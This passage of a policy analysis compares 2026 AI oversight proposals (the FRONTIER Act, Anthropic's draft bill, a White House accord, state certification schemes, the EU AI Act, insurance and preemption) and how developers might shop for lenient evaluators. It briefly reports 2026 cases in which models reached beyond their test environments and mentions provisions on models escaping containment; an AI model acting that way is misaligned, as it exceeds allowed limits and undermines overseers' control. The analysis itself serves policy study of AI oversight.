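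Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators, who would assess models every 180 days. However, the evaluators would need no licence. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify their own qualifications and that the department could never set standards for them. The pool of evaluators would therefore have no obvious limit, making it easier to find one that approves an unsafe system.

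An evaluator's approval or refusal wouldn't determine whether a model could be released. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. For the developer, this rule is disjunctive, because the model stays available if either the department or the court thinks it should.

If the department and the court were each as accurate as an overseer in the running example, the department acting alone would miss 20% of unsafe models and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. If both had to agree to stop a model and their mistakes were independent, they would miss 36% of unsafe models and wrongly stop only 1% of safe ones. A court that relied on the department's evidence would share some of its mistakes, so the figures would fall between those two cases.

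Under the FRONTIER Act, courts get involved only after the Secretary has ordered a model suspended. The model stays suspended while the developer challenges the order, and the judge decides only whether the Secretary acted lawfully. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while the department makes its case in court, and the judge decides whether the department is right. In an emergency, this difference could matter more than which institution makes the final decision.

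A reasonable argument for the extra vote is that officials might block a model to punish its developer, and an independent judge is a good check on such deliberate false rejections. Hashim thinks the draft reads as if it were written by a company that a capricious government had already targeted. But the draft doesn't seem to weigh false rejections and false approvals evenly. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

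The draft is stricter in other ways. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Hashim also praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. A company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

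The published terms don't expressly give any of the four layers the power to refuse a release. The layers also don't each examine the model separately. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the company's own controls work, so a danger that the controls were never designed to detect could get past all four layers.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

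Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an outside assessor or what independence means. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. In one of Desai's examples, a developer hires an evaluator for a narrow task and gets a favourable report because the worst risks fall outside that task. A developer can do this without changing evaluators, and a register of refusals wouldn't reveal it. Readers would have to compare what each report covered.

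### Certificates in Connecticut, California and Virginia

The state schemes reward developers for getting certified instead of requiring it. Connecticut's pilot, which became law in spring 2026, gives a certified company some help in court. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have gone further. According to AI Frontiers, developers could have gained protection from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Virginia has ordered a state commission to study IVOs, with a report due in November 2026.

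All these schemes are disjunctive if the developer can choose among several bodies, but this matters more when the reward is larger. A certificate that only counts as evidence can lose its value if a judge learns that the verifier approves everyone, whereas a full legal shield would be worth the same whoever issued it. Connecticut's weaker reward is probably the safer way to try the idea, although it may attract too few developers for anyone to learn much.

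### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two arrangements. Under the one for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, developers don't need a certificate before release. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

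A developer of general-purpose models cannot choose its overseer under the AI Act, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on those models. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gave it an Irish lead regulator for privacy, but a subsidiary would not change who enforces these rules. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators for the most capable models, but the developer appoints them and may go without if an early search finds nobody suitable.

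The Act has a different arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most makers of these systems assess their own systems. Some biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their faces or other bodily features, need a certificate from a notified body if the maker hasn't fully applied the EU's technical standards. Article 43 lets the maker choose any notified body, so one approval is enough. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, and the maker can't choose another.

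The AI Act limits shopping among notified bodies in two ways. Under Annex VII, the applicant must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. Under Article 45, notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. The declaration prevents a maker from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the quickest or most lenient, but not from trying them one after another. Unlike the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act doesn't require a notified body to report an application that the maker withdraws before a decision, so a maker that expects a refusal can withdraw before one is issued.

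### Newer plans and where the bills stand

Dario Amodei outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. His plan would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. It goes well beyond the draft leaked a month earlier. Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A fixed wait doesn't depend on an evaluator's approval, so developers can't avoid it by finding a lenient evaluator, though they could still argue about whether a new model counts as much stronger. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate.

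Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would strengthen courts as overseers after harm has occurred. They would also make any certificate that protects against lawsuits more valuable, giving developers more reason to shop around for one.

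| Law, bill or accord | Who picks the evaluator | Who could block a model under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer, among registered evaluators | Commerce Department and a court together | Under revision, not introduced |
| White House accord | Developer | No outside body | Signed, voluntary |
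| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, among up to five IVOs | Nobody | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, among accredited bodies | Nobody | Failed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission, for its own evaluations | Commission | In force |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | Maker, among notified bodies | The chosen notified body | Enacted |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

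### Would competing verifiers raise standards?

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would devise their own methods and compete for clients, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fall short. The nonprofit Fathom, which backed SB 813, has turned Dean Ball's version of the idea into model legislation.

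AI Frontiers summarises the case for using private verifiers. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their tests.

In principle, the design answers the objection that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Verifiers may compete to be cheaper or cleverer, but the government sets the outcome they must all achieve and revokes the licence of any that is too lenient to achieve it. This works only if the government can see the outcome in time.

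A government usually can't judge verifiers by whether their clients have catastrophes. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 2% chance. If each verifier has five clients, then after 20 years the lenient one has a 13% chance of having had no accidents, and the strict one has a 63% chance of having had at least one. A government that went by accidents alone could easily punish the wrong verifier, and by then the technology would have changed many times.

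Smaller incidents happen more often, so they give a government more evidence. Mascellino mentions cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which models reached beyond their test environments. If minor incidents predict major ones, a government that counted such cases might be able to tell careless verifiers from careful ones within a few years. But counting them would give verifiers a reason to help their clients report fewer.

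Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects competition to push standards the other way. Hashim quotes his prediction that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Bullock was talking about a system without licences or standards, so his argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. It still has some force, because New York's vehicle inspectors passed more cars where they faced more competitors, even though they were licensed.

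Licensing can keep out the worst verifiers and narrow the range between the strictest and the most lenient, but it can't by itself make developers prefer a strict one. For that, customers, insurers or courts have to give more weight to a stricter verifier's approval. Otherwise, the government has to take the choice of verifier away from developers.

### Insurance and a clearinghouse

An essay published by AI Frontiers and LawAI proposes replacing developer-chosen verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have to judge how risky a developer was before setting a price and could lose money if it underestimated the risk, whereas a verifier keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous model.

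Compulsory insurance is still disjunctive in form, since a developer needs only one insurer to agree and will look for the lowest quote. That quote tends to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk, which is the winner's curse again. But here the insurer bears the loss from its own mistake, so it has a reason to learn from experience and quote more cautiously. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, where firms that bore their own losses set a strict standard for approval.

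Very large policies would work a little differently. If a developer needed $10 billion of cover and each of 20 insurers would take on at most $1 billion, the developer would have to satisfy ten of them. This would create a threshold rule without any law requiring one. The rule would be much weaker than it looks if nine of the ten accepted a leading insurer's terms.

An insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay. If an accident that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening each year, society's expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose $100,000 a year from the same accident, a thousandth as much, and would spend on checking in proportion to that smaller loss. Insurance seems a promising way to make a chosen overseer careful about harms of up to a few billion dollars, such as those from many cyberattacks,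 but it would do little about the worst catastrophes unless a government set the price or reviewed the insurer's assessment.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a central clearinghouse. How much it would reduce shopping for lenient evaluators would depend on its powers. If it only published a list of qualified evaluators, developers could use the list to find the most lenient one. If it also stored every report, including unfinished ones, a new evaluator could see why the last one had left. If it assigned the evaluators and paid them from a common fund, it would reproduce most of what worked in Gujarat. Without a veto, it could still do all of this and would add little delay for developers. If it made every evaluator use the same tests, however, they could all make the same mistakes.

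### One national veto or many

The FRONTIER Act would create new federal regulatory powers and override some state ones, which lawyers call preemption. States could no longer impose their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report safety incidents. The bill would also expressly bar states from requiring certification "or other approval" before a developer trains or releases a model, so far as the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, so no state could create a veto on those grounds.

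According to Hashim, both this bill and Anthropic's draft would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on child safety, and under the FRONTIER Act they could still regulate how businesses use AI. The bill would stop states from setting their own standard, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

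Ripon Advance reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Requiring many ethics boards to approve one study raises the same concern. If each of 50 states independently refused 1% of safe models, about 39% of safe models would be refused by at least one state. Each refusal would close only that state's market, but a developer that sells one version nationwide might have to redesign it for everyone. The states would also struggle to hire enough people who can test a frontier model, and would probably rely on the same few evaluators. For dangers that cross state borders, one well-staffed national regulator with a real veto would very likely do better than 50 weak ones.

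The strength of that argument depends on what replaces the states. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary replaces them and may order a stop but is not required to. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating any new regulator. This proposal would remove possible vetoes without adding any.

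The wording of Anthropic's draft, unlike that of the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is today. Cimino accepted that the wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

Preemption also prevents states from adding stronger rules later. The federal regulator under the FRONTIER Act could update its requirements as models change, but under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim reads it, only another act of Congress could tighten the requirements. Most existing state duties concern disclosure, so preemption would mainly block vetoes that states might create after something goes wrong.

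Congress has less drastic options. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override covers a narrower subject but has no end date. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states be stricter, as it does for much factory pollution. States could then catch dangers the federal regulator misses, but developers would still have to comply with some differing state laws.
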